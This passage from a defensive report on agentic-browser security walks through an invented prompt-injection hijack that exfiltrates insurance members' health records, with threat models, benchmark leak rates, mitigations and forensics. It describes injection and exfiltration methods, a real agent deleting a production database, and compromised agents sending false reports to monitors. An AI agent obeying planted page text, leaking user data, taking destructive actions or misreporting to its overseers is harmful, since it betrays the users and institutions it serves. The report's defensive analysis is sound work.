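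STRIDE therefore covers all five links, including the log, which the trifecta and the Rule of Two leave out. But none of its six categories describes a program that mistakes data for instructions, so a team unfamiliar with prompt injection could draw an accurate diagram, treat the supplier's page as harmless text and never think of the attack.

The diagram can also mislead. It shows a clear boundary between the supplier's site and the agent, where a developer of ordinary software could check incoming data. But it shows the agent as a single box, so readers can't see that the agent's language model mixes that data with the user's request in one stream.

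### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) is a framework designed for AI agents. An analyst using it assigns each component of the agent to one of seven layers, lists the threats to each layer, and then traces how an attack could pass between layers. Mudryi and colleagues applied MAESTRO to browsing agents in what they describe as the first end-to-end threat model for these systems. Their model ends with tables that describe each threat and give its possible impact, its severity and an example.

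The middle column below condenses their mapping, and the last column applies it to the invented incident.

| Layer | Parts of a browsing agent | In the invented incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model and the part that interprets screenshots | The language model takes the supplier's text for an instruction |
| 2. Data operations | Page code, extracted text, screenshots, cookies | The supplier's text enters the agent's input |
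| 3. Agent frameworks | Prompt templates, the agent's loop, its list of tools | The software turns the language model's replies into clicks and typing |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The browser, its sandbox, network proxies | The handler's signed-in browser opens the records and sends them out |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs, action records, stored screenshots | The logs name the handler and may contain diagnoses |
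| 6. Security and compliance | Stored credentials, lists of allowed sites, rules for personal data | No rule stops members' data from going to the outside site |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Other agents and shared knowledge | Not involved |

Mudryi and colleagues chose MAESTRO over methods based on STRIDE because, in their view, those methods have traditionally concentrated on attacks against machine learning itself, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to confuse a model. A browsing agent also faces threats from web pages, its tools and the tasks users give it. Attackers can use text on a page to steal credentials or get around a list of allowed sites, without tampering with the language model.

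This is a fair criticism of how researchers had applied STRIDE to AI, but less convincing as one of STRIDE itself, which was designed for ordinary software and can cover credentials and web traffic well. MAESTRO's practical advantage is that an analyst who goes through its layers has to consider the language model, the agent's software, the browser and the logs separately. Different people usually look after these, so the layers also help a company decide who should fix each weakness.

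An attack rarely stays in one layer. Mudryi and colleagues describe a single malicious string that enters through layer 2 or 7, changes the language model's behaviour in layer 1, leads to harmful tool calls in layer 3, and takes effect in the browser in layer 4. They conclude that a company should treat the layers as interdependent. In Browser Use, for example, they found that the list of allowed sites, a sensible control in layer 6, failed because code in the browser component misread addresses.

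MAESTRO also helps investigators find private data in places that no attacker touched. Mudryi and colleagues rate leaks through an agent's own logs as critical, citing a stored screenshot of a bank page that every engineer with access to the monitoring system can see. If the invented insurer's agent saved screenshots as it worked, they would also contain the members' diagnoses. An investigator who looked only for data going to the attacker could miss these copies. The tables also list the risk that a compromised agent may report false results to the monitoring system, so the investigator should compare the agent's own log with the browser's and the network's.

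The framework's breadth makes it slow to use. Its published tables list more than two dozen threats, and many concern fleets of browsers on company servers. An attack that escapes from a server container has little relevance to an agent in one employee's browser. The severity ratings can also become outdated quickly. In May 2025, Mudryi and colleagues rated the poisoning of an agent's working memory as low severity, but by the end of the year it had its own entry in a prominent list of the ten main risks for agents.

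### OWASP's list for agents

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a list of security risks from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common weaknesses in web software. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, announced the list in December 2025 and reported that hundreds of experts had contributed. They linked most of its entries to real incidents or demonstrated attacks. For example, they linked the hijacking of an agent's goals to EchoLeak.

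A team compares the design of its agent, or its account of an incident, with each of the ten entries. It ends up with a set of standard labels and the recommended measures for each. Three entries fit the invented incident well:

- **ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack.** The supplier's page replaced the handler's goal with the attacker's. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, explains that agents interpret text as intent, so a small planted instruction can change an entire plan.
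- **ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation.** The agent used legitimate tools, for opening pages and submitting forms, to do harm. According to Sotiropoulos, each step in such an attack can be within policy and have the right permissions.
- **ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse.** The agent used the handler's open session for a purpose that the handler never approved. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises this entry as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking access that they have inherited.

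The incident would also have fallen under ASI06 (Memory and Context Poisoning) if the agent had saved the supplier's instructions for later sessions, and under ASI09 (Human-Agent Trust Exploitation) if the agent had persuaded the handler to approve the transfer. Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI09 with a finance employee who approves a fraudulent payment because an assistant claims to have checked it against company policy.

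The entries overlap, so two teams may label the same incident differently. ASI10, Rogue Agents, covers agents that depart from their intended purpose. Sotiropoulos includes compromised agents in this category, so the invented agent could qualify. But the example for ASI10 is an agent at the software company Replit that deleted a production database with no outside attacker, and the invented agent showed no sign of trouble after it completed the injected instructions. ASI01 is more informative because it directs attention to the supplier's page.

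OWASP also publishes a list of security risks for applications built on language models in general. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third. Excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more power to act than is safe, was sixth in the 2025 edition. All three risks were present in the invented incident.

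A weakness ranked high on either list isn't necessarily serious for a particular company. ASI03 is a much smaller risk for an insurer whose agent never opens the claims system than for one whose staff leave the system open all day. The lists also name the parts of an attack without showing how they connect. An analyst can use the Trail of Bits model to work out those connections.

### MITRE ATLAS

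MITRE ATLAS classifies attacks on AI systems by what the attacker does. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attacks on computer networks. ATLAS divides an attack into tactics, the attacker's intermediate goals, and techniques, the ways to achieve them. It also contains case studies of real attacks and research demonstrations.

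An investigator lists the attacker's actions in order and finds the closest technique for each. In the version current at the end of 2025, the relevant entries for the invented incident were:

- **LLM Prompt Injection**, in its indirect form, for the text on the supplier's page.
- **AI Agent Tool Invocation**, for making the agent use its browser tools.
- **Data from AI Services**, for collecting the members' records through those tools.
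- **Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation**, for submitting the records to the outside form.

Security teams can use the resulting chain to compare incidents and check whether their monitoring would detect each step. MITRE revises the catalogue regularly, so an investigation report should state which version it uses. OWASP (2026) links the risks in its language-model list to ATLAS and to its own list for agents, so a team that starts with one catalogue can find the matching entries in another.

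ATLAS is less useful for problems that nobody caused on purpose. The model company received a copy of the records through the agent's normal operation, not through an attacker's technique. The log that makes the handler appear responsible likewise reflects a weakness in the insurer's record-keeping. An investigator who followed only the attacker's steps would probably leave out both problems.

### LINDDUN and LIINE4DU

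Security models mainly describe danger to an organisation's systems and information, while privacy models start with harm to the people whose data it holds. In the invented incident, those people include the 1,200 members and the claims handler, whose name is in the access log.

Researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, developed LINDDUN as a counterpart to STRIDE. It uses the same kind of diagram, but the analyst considers seven privacy threats for each part of the system: linking data about a person, identifying the person behind the data, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and unintervenability, and non-compliance.

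The most obvious threat in the invented incident is data disclosure, but an analyst using LINDDUN would also look at what the attacker could do next. The attacker could link a member's name and diagnosis to an address or employer from another leak, then use the result for blackmail. Taking only the names would still cause some harm through what LINDDUN calls detecting, because a name's presence in a claims system reveals that the person has made a claim. Unawareness, another LINDDUN threat, applies if the insurer never told its members that a browsing agent would read their records or that a model company would receive them.

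STRIDE lists repudiation as a threat because an organisation needs to prove who did what, while LINDDUN lists non-repudiation as a threat because a person may be unable to deny something that a record attributes to them. Both threats arise from the same line in the insurer's access log. The insurer cannot prove that the attacker caused the agent to open 1,200 records, and the handler cannot easily show that they did not open the records themselves. Logging whether the agent or the person acted would help with both problems.

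The AEPD recommends assessing agents with its own method, LIINE4DU, which it published as version 1.0 in October 2024. The name stands for linking, identification, inaccuracy, non-repudiation, exclusion, four threats that begin with D (detection, data breach, deception and disclosure), and unawareness and unintervenability.

Inaccuracy is a useful addition because the 40 altered diagnosis codes fit it exactly, even though nobody outside the company has seen them. LINDDUN has no category for wrong data, so an analyst would have to include the altered codes under non-compliance, as a breach of the GDPR's accuracy principle. "Data breach" also matches the term that determines whether the insurer must notify the AEPD.

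An organisation can use the results in a data protection impact assessment, the formal study that the GDPR requires before processing likely to create a high risk. According to the AEPD, adding an agent does not automatically require such an assessment, but an organisation that already has one should review it. The GDPR specifically requires an assessment for the large-scale use of health data, so the insurer should have had one for its claims system before it added the agent.

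Neither privacy model explains how the theft happened. The analysis would be almost the same if the handler had sent the list of diagnoses to a stranger by mistake. The models are therefore useful for deciding what to tell the members, but of little use for finding the weakness in the browser.

### The links each model reveals

The table applies each threat model to the five links in the invented incident and to the legal duties that followed. A dash means the model has no category for that link, although an experienced analyst might still notice it.

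| Threat model | Instructions on the page | Members' records opened | Copy to the model company | Records sent out | Log names the handler | Legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | INJECTION | CTX_IN | CTX_IN | CTX_OUT | – | – |
| Lethal trifecta | Untrusted content | Private data | – | External communication | – | – |
| Rule of Two | [A] | [B] | – | [C] | – | Only through the AEPD's guide |
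| STRIDE | Spoofing | Elevation of privilege | Information disclosure | Information disclosure | Repudiation | – |
| MAESTRO | Layers 1 and 2 | Layers 3 and 4 | – | Layers 3, 4 and 6 | Layer 5 | In part, through layer 6 |
| OWASP's list for agents | ASI01 | ASI03 | – | ASI02 | – | – |
| MITRE ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection | Data from AI Services | – | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | – | – |
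| LINDDUN | – | Data disclosure | Data disclosure, unawareness | Data disclosure, linking | Non-repudiation | Non-compliance |
| LIINE4DU | – | Disclosure | Disclosure, unawareness | Data breach | Non-repudiation | Data protection law |

LINDDUN and LIINE4DU address legal duties most directly. LINDDUN's non-compliance category would lead an analyst to notice a missing contract with the model company, and a data protection authority designed LIINE4DU for organisations subject to the GDPR. MAESTRO has a compliance layer, and Mudryi and colleagues list regulatory fines among the possible effects of data leaks through logs, but neither connects a threat to a particular law. The Rule of Two has no legal content, and is legally relevant in Spain only because of the AEPD's guide.

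None of the models includes breach-reporting deadlines, and the privacy models cover only data protection. An insurer that relied on LIINE4DU would probably remember to notify the AEPD on Friday, but it would need a separate list of its duties to remember the report due to the insurance supervisor two days earlier.

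## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A company that expects some injections to succeed can still prevent a theft by blocking one of the steps that follow. In the invented incident, the agent had to open the claims system, read the members' records and send them to an outside website. OpenAI, in *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, advises developers to constrain the impact of manipulation "even if some attacks succeed". Each such measure also makes the agent less useful to the user, because a hijacked agent uses the same abilities as a helpful one.

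### Agents without the user's sign-ins

An agent with no access to the user's sessions cannot read the data behind them. The simplest way to arrange this is to run the agent in a separate browser profile, which has its own cookies, history and saved passwords, and keep signed-in work in the everyday profile. Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser instance or a minimal, sandboxed browser engine. The tools then cannot use the user's cookies, read the browsing history or sign the user in to an attacker's account. A hijacked agent could still send out anything the user had typed into the chat.

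The agent also can no longer answer email or check an order. Trail of Bits suggests asking the user to sign in again inside the isolated browser when a task needs an account. This adds a step for the user and exposes that one account for as long as the session lasts.

OpenAI offered a similar choice in Atlas before closing the browser. In "logged out mode", the agent did not use existing cookies and was not logged in to any account without the user's specific approval, according to product text quoted by Willison. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, recommended this mode for any task that didn't need an account. He thought logged-in mode best suited narrow tasks on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart, and was riskier for vague requests to review emails and act on them. A comment in mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT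 Atlas* (2025) questions whether people would choose the safer mode "when logged in mode is right there". An employer can remove that choice by allowing the agent to run only in a signed-out profile.

OpenAI's newer agents, called dots, start out separate from the user's browser. Each has its own computer, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). But since 2 December 2026, a dot has been able to sign in to websites with the user's saved logins, once the user approves. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that with the password manager 1Password, the model never sees the password, but the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. Hiding the password prevents its theft, but a hijacker could still reach the data in the account long after the user's single approval.

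### Narrower accounts and lists of sites

If a task needs an account, the company can reduce what that account can open. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, the data an agent can reach in a company's connected apps depends in practice on the permissions in each source system, the access granted to each app and how the agent signs in. The invented claims handler's account could open 1,200 members' records. If the claims system had shown each handler only the 60 cases assigned to them, the same injection could have exposed at most 60 people, but a handler covering for a sick colleague would have had to request access to that colleague's cases.

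The agent's own tools can also be narrower. Trail of Bits proposes replacing a general tool that opens any page with one tool per service, such as a dedicated Gmail tool. An agent might need dozens of these tools and would work poorly on unfamiliar websites, which people often want a browsing agent to handle.

Administrators can also block an agent from particular sites. Team and Enterprise customers can restrict Anthropic's extension to approved sites or block chosen sites regardless of what the user permits, according to the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. OpenAI lets Enterprise and Edu administrators set similar rules, according to Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026). Other organisations can use Chrome's extension policy to keep the ChatGPT extension off their payroll or payment sites.

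However, OpenAI's site rules do not apply when ChatGPT controls the browser through Computer Use, which operates programs directly instead of going through the extension. An insurer that blocked the claims system in the extension would also have to restrict Computer Use.

### Limits on where data can go

OpenAI's strictest control of this kind is Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says that browsing in this mode uses only cached copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The limits are deterministic, meaning the software applies them every time, whatever the model has read. An injection in a cached page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer.

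OpenAI also disables deep research and agent mode in Lockdown Mode. The setting therefore protects someone discussing sensitive documents with a chatbot, but it offers no way to run a browsing agent safely. OpenAI does not promise that these restrictions will stop all data from escaping. It lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks in a statement quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*.

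Google uses a narrower limit in Chrome. According to Parker, Chrome checks web addresses composed by the model, which could contain private data, and allows only known, public ones. This blocks the simplest exfiltration channel and leaves most browsing unaffected. It would not by itself stop an agent from typing the data into a form on a well-known public service. A list of approved destinations can have the same weakness, as Claude Cowork's did.

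### What people do with a request for approval

Many products prompt the user for approval before the agent takes a risky step. OpenAI says ChatGPT's extension does this before using each new website, and the user can allow the site for the current chat, always allow it, or decline. Chrome prompts the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking or medical sites, or signs in with Google's password manager. It is also meant to pause before purchases, payments and messages.

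A request for approval prevents a theft only if the user reads it and refuses. In Anthropic's August 2026 study of software developers, 13.6% refused a dangerous command. If the claims handler behaved like those developers, approval requests would prevent about one theft in seven. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) similarly found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation.

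People do heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that users continued past about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only about a quarter of its malware and phishing warnings. A rare, specific warning may therefore work much better than a routine one. Trail of Bits similarly argues that users shown the exact text an agent is about to read may accept long documents "blindly", but that a short preview could help.

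OpenAI's *Prompt injections* advises users to review the details before they confirm an action. When Atlas launched, Willison objected that its main defence seemed to be a user watching the agent constantly, which removes much of the reason for having an agent.

Claude in Chrome shows how much depends on the chosen setting:

- In "Manually approve", Claude proposes a plan that names the websites it will use, and must ask before going beyond it.
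- In "Automatically approve", Claude reviews each action for signs of injection or exfiltration, blocks those it considers unsafe and sometimes asks the user.
- In "Skip all approvals", Claude does not pause and nothing checks its actions.

A plan suits the handler's task because the handler could easily check a list of three suppliers, and a later request to open the claims system would look out of place. A user who chooses "Always allow actions on this site" gives up some of that protection, but Claude should still ask before downloading files, granting authorisations or entering potentially sensitive information.

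Anthropic's guide describes "Skip all approvals" as running without pauses, but elsewhere lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode, including entering sensitive information. An administrator should test which description holds. The guide also prohibits Claude from carrying out instructions found in emails or web content. If only the model's training enforces this prohibition, it cannot limit the damage from a successful injection, because the injection succeeds only when the prohibition has already failed.

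Some researchers hope to have agents ask users for permission less often. UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* lists one project that used a study of people's permission decisions to build a model that predicts such decisions, and another that compares six designs for a permission assistant. A system that predicts a careless user's approvals could reproduce the carelessness, so it matters whose decisions the system learns from.

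### The same-origin policy applied to a conversation

A browser can also base its decision on where the agent's information came from. Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents in this way:

1. Start each chat with an empty list of origins.
2. When the agent loads a page or an attachment, add its origin to the list. Treat every file as a separate origin.
3. Before the agent makes a request, count the origins on the list.
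   - If there are none, allow the request.
   - If there is one, allow requests only to that origin.
   - If there are several, allow no requests.

The last case is strict because nobody can tell which of several origins influenced the model's output. Web search returns text from many places, so Trail of Bits would allow a search only while the list is empty.

In the invented incident, the supplier's page would be the only origin on the list when the injection took effect, so the browser would block the agent's request to the claims system. The browser would also block a visit to the next supplier, so the handler would need to start a new chat for each supplier or open the pages and give them to the agent, which could then compare them without making any requests. The rule would not stop the Instagram attack, which stays within one origin. Trail of Bits does not report testing the proposal.

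### How SOPBench measures leaks between origins

SOPBench, Wang and colleagues' benchmark, pairs ten categories of pages that hold private data, including banking, insurance and pharmacy accounts, with five destinations (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms), giving 50 combinations. GPT-5.4 generated most of the pages, and the researchers added some saved copies of real ones.

The tests covered five agentic browsers with six models in total. They included 100 runs per combination of sites for the three open-source browsers, and three per combination for Comet and Atlas, which a person had to operate.

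The researchers wrote some injections by hand to resemble ordinary page content. For the open-source browsers, they also used an automated search in which one model wrote candidate injections, the browser performed the full two-page task with each, and another model scored the results and explained the failures. Each new round started from the best candidates of the previous one. The table gives the leak rates for insurance data in BrowserOS with GPT-5.4.

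| Destination | Hand-written injection | After automated search |
|---|---|---|
| X | 46% | 78% |
| Discord | 39% | 68% |
| GitHub | 57% | 63% |
| Reddit | 7% | 53% |
| Google Forms | 100% | 100% |

Hand-written injections also succeeded on the saved copies of real pages, in 40% to 100% of BrowserOS runs depending on the model and the sites, so artificial pages do not seem to explain these results. When both agents used GPT-5.4 mini, the older research agent SeeAct had a leak rate above 80% in 32 of the 50 combinations, compared with 21 for BrowserOS, whose built-in instructions warn the model about injections.

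In the tests without an attacker, all three models leaked the framed page's data in every run. A defence that only scans for malicious text could not have prevented these leaks, because there was no malicious text to find.

### How SOPGuard follows the data

Wang and colleagues then added a defence called SOPGuard to BrowserOS. It uses information-flow control, a method that attaches labels to data and checks them when the data moves. It works in four steps:

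1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with a label for the page's origin.
2. When the agent derives something new, such as a summary or an average, SOPGuard has the model identify which stored items it used. The new item receives the labels of all of them.
3. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
4. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the action, shows the user the origins involved and offers two buttons, "Approve" and "Deny".

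In the paper's notation, an item *r* derived from a set of earlier items *J* has all of their labels, so *O(r)* = ⋃ *O(j)* for all *j* in *J*. The agent can write *r* to page *k* without a warning only if every label in *O(r)* equals *o(k)*. An average of two suppliers' prices would carry both suppliers' labels, so typing it into either supplier's site would trigger a warning.

SOPGuard avoids many false alarms by tracking which items the agent used. A cruder system could label everything the agent writes with every site it has visited. An agent that had once read the claims system would then trigger a warning whenever it typed anything elsewhere, even text taken entirely from the current page.

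### SOPGuard's results and their limits

Wang and colleagues recorded no violations in SOPBench when using SOPGuard, with or without an attacker, and found no statistically significant loss of usefulness. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 scored 0.328 without SOPGuard and 0.324 with it, and it completed all 100 harmless tasks across different sites either way. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer with SOPGuard. Mind2Web tasks, for example, averaged 135.1 seconds instead of 132.4. SOPGuard's extra calls to the model also cost money.

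The violation rate of zero depends on Wang and colleagues counting a transfer as authorised if the user approves it. The result therefore shows that SOPGuard interrupted the transfers, but not that real users would have refused them. An ordinary task, such as sending a friend the details of an order, can trigger the same warning. People who see many warnings during legitimate tasks may stop reading them.

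SOPBench also counts only data that the agent types into a page. The researchers describe checks on the tools that enter text, so their tests do not show whether SOPGuard would catch data hidden in a web address.

Another weakness is that SOPGuard uses a language model to work out where text came from, and an injection could try to mislead that model. Human annotators checked this tracking on data from up to ten origins. For GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3, the average overlap with the correct labels was at least 0.955, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 mini was less accurate. Hand-written injections aimed at the tracking had almost no effect, but an automated search produced slightly more violations after many more attempts. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger attack may exist.

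SOPGuard still compares well with programs that try to recognise hostile pages. Wang and colleagues tested five such detectors. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of hostile pages at any destination, but wrongly flagged 6% to 44% of clean ones. BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of hostile pages. SOPGuard avoids this trade-off because it does not have to classify pages as hostile or clean.

### Chrome's sets of permitted origins

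Google's design for Chrome restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task. A gating function, which never receives web content, sorts their origins into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. Chrome withholds everything else from the model, including frames from unrelated sites. The agent cannot add an origin without the function's approval.

Users should see fewer prompts than with SOPGuard, since the browser judges relevance itself. But once two writable sites are on the list, the agent can carry data between them. If the handler's task had required both the claims system and a supplier's order form, this design would have allowed diagnoses to pass from the claims system to the form. If the browser wrongly judged a site irrelevant, it would block legitimate work, and Parker expects Google to adjust the function so that this happens less often.

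Google initially released a simpler version that tracked only the writable set. That may be why Gemini in Chrome could read a frame from another origin, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026.

All these rules also depend on the browser protecting the agent's software. Lee and colleagues broke that protection in all nine agentic browsers and extensions they tested. They advise developers to verify where each prompt comes from and restrict access to the agent's stored data.

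### A planner that never reads the web

An origin rule still lets the same model read untrusted pages and choose the next action. In *Separating Control and Data Planes for Safe Agentic Browsing*, Pupneja regards this as the underlying flaw. A stricter design divides the work between a planner and an executor. The planner writes the steps in advance from the user's request, without seeing any web content. The executor reads the pages and returns the values the plan requires, but cannot add steps.

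For the claims handler, the plan might be to open three suppliers' sites, find the price on each, and list the suppliers from cheapest to most expensive. An injection could make the executor return a false price, but it could not send the agent to the claims system, because the plan contains no such step.

This works best when the planner can predict the steps. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested a system, CaMeL, on simulated email, banking and travel tools. It completed 77% of tasks with provable security, while an undefended agent completed 84%. Web browsing is less predictable because an agent often has to see a page before it can choose what to click.

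*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer's screen. The planner writes every step and alternative branch before the agent receives any screen content. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks that include web browsing, the system retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also steer the agent into the wrong branch of a valid plan by changing what appeared on the screen. The security guarantee therefore reduces usefulness much more for agents that operate a screen than for agents that use well-defined tools.

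Google borrowed part of this design for Chrome. The planning model still reads web pages, but a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, receives only metadata about each proposed action and vetoes any action that does not serve the user's goal. Page text cannot reach the critic directly, so an injection has to make the planning model propose an action that looks relevant to that goal. Opening a claims system during a price comparison would look irrelevant, but sending extra details in a supplier's enquiry form might pass. Parker gives no figures for how many attacks the critic stops. OpenAI also has a separate check before a dot acts.

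### The case for a ban at work

Some employers may prefer to block browsing agents altogether. *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, published by the research firm Gartner in December 2025, advised security chiefs to do this for the foreseeable future. A ban does not depend on an employee's attention or a model's judgement, and it also prevents the routine copying of customers' records to a model provider. These are strong arguments for a company that handles health data and gains little from the agents.

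A ban gives up the work an agent could have done and tempts employees to use one on a personal device, where the company has no controls or logs. It also has to cover features, not just named products. A company that had blocked only the Atlas application would have missed the ChatGPT extension that took over some of its features. Digital Matters reports that the extension also works in Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi.

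A partial ban keeps agents away from systems that hold sensitive data and allows them elsewhere. Employees can still use an agent for public research, which needs no access to customers' records.

### The invented incident with each measure in place

The table assumes that the injection succeeds and that each measure works as designed.

| Measure | Step blocked | Would it stop the theft? | Cost to the handler |
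|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-out profile | Opening the records | Yes | The agent cannot help with work accounts |
| Access to assigned cases only | Opening most records | No, but it reduces the loss | Covering for colleagues takes longer |
| Claims system blocked for agents | Opening the records | Yes | No agent help with claims |
| Approved suppliers' sites only | Opening the records and sending them | Yes | New suppliers need approval |
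| Approval for each new site | Opening the records or sending them | Only if the handler refuses | Frequent interruptions |
| Trail of Bits' origin rule | Opening the records | Yes | One supplier per chat |
| SOPGuard | Typing the records into the form | Only if the handler refuses | Warnings during legitimate transfers |
| Chrome's full origin sets | Opening the records and sending them | Yes, if the gating function judges the claims system irrelevant | Some relevant sites may be blocked |
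| Planner and executor | Opening the records | Yes, though prices may be false | Less reliable on unpredictable pages |
| Complete ban | Starting the agent | Yes | No agent |

Measures that act before the agent opens the records can also keep the diagnoses from reaching the company that runs the model. If SOPGuard stopped the agent at the attacker's form, that company would already have received them, and the insurer might still have to assess that disclosure. Controls on sending data do little against a hijacker who wants to damage records. In the variation where the agent deletes 15 claims, it could do so by clicking, without typing anything or contacting another site.

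For this task, the insurer could have used a signed-out profile and blocked the agent from the claims system, and lost almost nothing. The choice is harder when a handler wants help answering a clinic's email. In that case, the insurer would have to limit the agent to that one claim and have the handler check the reply before sending it.

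## Investigating an incident and grading its severity

If these measures fail, the insurer has to reconstruct what the agent did and on whose instructions. Its ordinary logs show only part of this, because most identify an account but not who was using it.

### Person, agent or attacker

In the invented incident, the claims system's log shows the same account, computer and session as it would if the handler had opened the 1,200 records by hand. According to The Hacker News' *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (2026), an article by the security company Token, the company can distinguish its own agent's actions from the user's because it also owns the application the agent works in. The agent reports when it has control, and Token records every action, including blocked ones. An insurer's claims system receives no such reports from another company's browser.

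Some agents are especially hard to recognise. The AI Agent Index found no documented technical identifier for Comet, whose requests appear to come from the user's own internet address. In a complaint quoted by Educated Guesswork, Amazon alleges that Comet presents its agent's activity as ordinary use of Google Chrome. A draft standard called Web Bot Auth would let an agent sign its requests so that a site could verify which agent sent them. The signature would not identify the person the agent works for, and it would still be valid if the agent were hijacked.

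Behaviour identifies browsing agents more reliably than browser features do. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test website. A classifier that used only browser features such as fonts and screen size had an F1 score of 0.82, while one that used typing, scrolling and mouse movements scored above 0.999. Several agents pasted whole passages at once, and Claude usually filled in a field without pressing any keys. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one of the seven agents.

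*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combined behaviour with the timing and technical details of each connection, and identified six agents, human users and traditional crawlers with 100% accuracy. Both teams used websites they had built to record these signals. The insurer could use the method only if its claims system had been recording them before Monday. Even then, password managers and accessibility software can fill in fields without keystrokes, so a single form completed that way would be weak evidence against a person's account of events.

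These methods distinguish a person from an agent, but they cannot show whether the agent was following its user or an attacker. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) reviewed what investigators can learn about AI systems with existing forensic methods. They concluded that these methods can show what an AI system did, but linking its actions to a user's input requires new techniques. Without that link, an investigator cannot attribute a malicious action to a person.

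In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) propose sorting an agent's actions into four groups: actions the user directly instructed, actions the agent inferred from an ambiguous instruction, actions it started on its own, and actions whose origin cannot be determined. Classifying a hijack requires a fifth group, for actions that follow instructions in outside content. The best evidence for placing the hypothetical theft in this fifth group would be a transcript in which the handler asks for a price comparison, the agent reads the supplier's page, and only then does it open the claims system, following instructions on that page.

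### The records and how long they last

The table lists the main records an investigator could look for.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims system's access log | The insurer | Account, time and records opened | As long as the insurer chooses |
| Network log | The insurer | Destination, time and amount of data | As long as the insurer chooses |
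| Browser history | The handler's computer | Pages visited | About 90 days in Chrome, unless the user deletes it |
| Agent's transcript | The provider, the computer or both | Prompts, replies and actions | Depends on the product and its settings |
| Page captures | The provider, the computer or both | What the agent read | Sometimes only until the agent has summarised the page |
| Agent's memory | The provider or the computer | Instructions saved for later | Until it expires or someone deletes it |
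| The hostile page | The site's owner | The injection | Until somebody changes it |

The session transcript is usually the most useful record. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes session records that contain prompts, responses, tool calls, timestamps and the user's verified identity. According to Anthropic's documentation, the service now also covers Claude in Chrome for people signed in with a Claude Enterprise account. A company has to switch on recording beforehand, and Anthropic warns that it cannot fill in activity from before then. If the handler had used a personal account, the insurer would have no such transcript to request.

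Google Cloud says that its agent in Chrome writes a work log in the browser tab, and that Chrome's history tags the background pages the agent visited. It describes these tags only for background pages, so an investigator should not assume that a person opened every untagged page.

Other traces may remain on the computer after the user clears the browser. According to Fortuna (2026), a guide for forensic examiners, Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome keep conversation data in the browser's local databases and caches. Clearing the data marks records for deletion, but the browser may not overwrite them until later. Crash-recovery files can also preserve what the assistant's side panel last displayed. The guide reports no controlled tests, and one of its file paths is for the old version of Edge that Microsoft stopped supporting in 2021, so an examiner should check each location on the browser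 version involved.

Gruber and Hilgert ran controlled tests on OpenClaw, an assistant that is not an agentic browser. They compared copies of a computer's disk from before and after each action. OpenClaw's transcripts paired every tool call with its result, and when a user deleted a session, the software only renamed the transcript file. OpenClaw also kept a separate runtime log, but it deleted log files more than 24 hours old the next time its logger started. If an action appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript, somebody may have altered the transcript.

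Even a complete set of files leaves gaps. OpenClaw did not store the exact text given to the model at each decision, and many providers release only a summary of a model's reasoning, which may omit whatever influenced the decision. Gruber and Hilgert found that the same request could leave different traces, since a request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes changed a file of recurring duties. So if the insurer repeated the handler's request and the agent behaved properly, that would not prove the handler had stolen the records.

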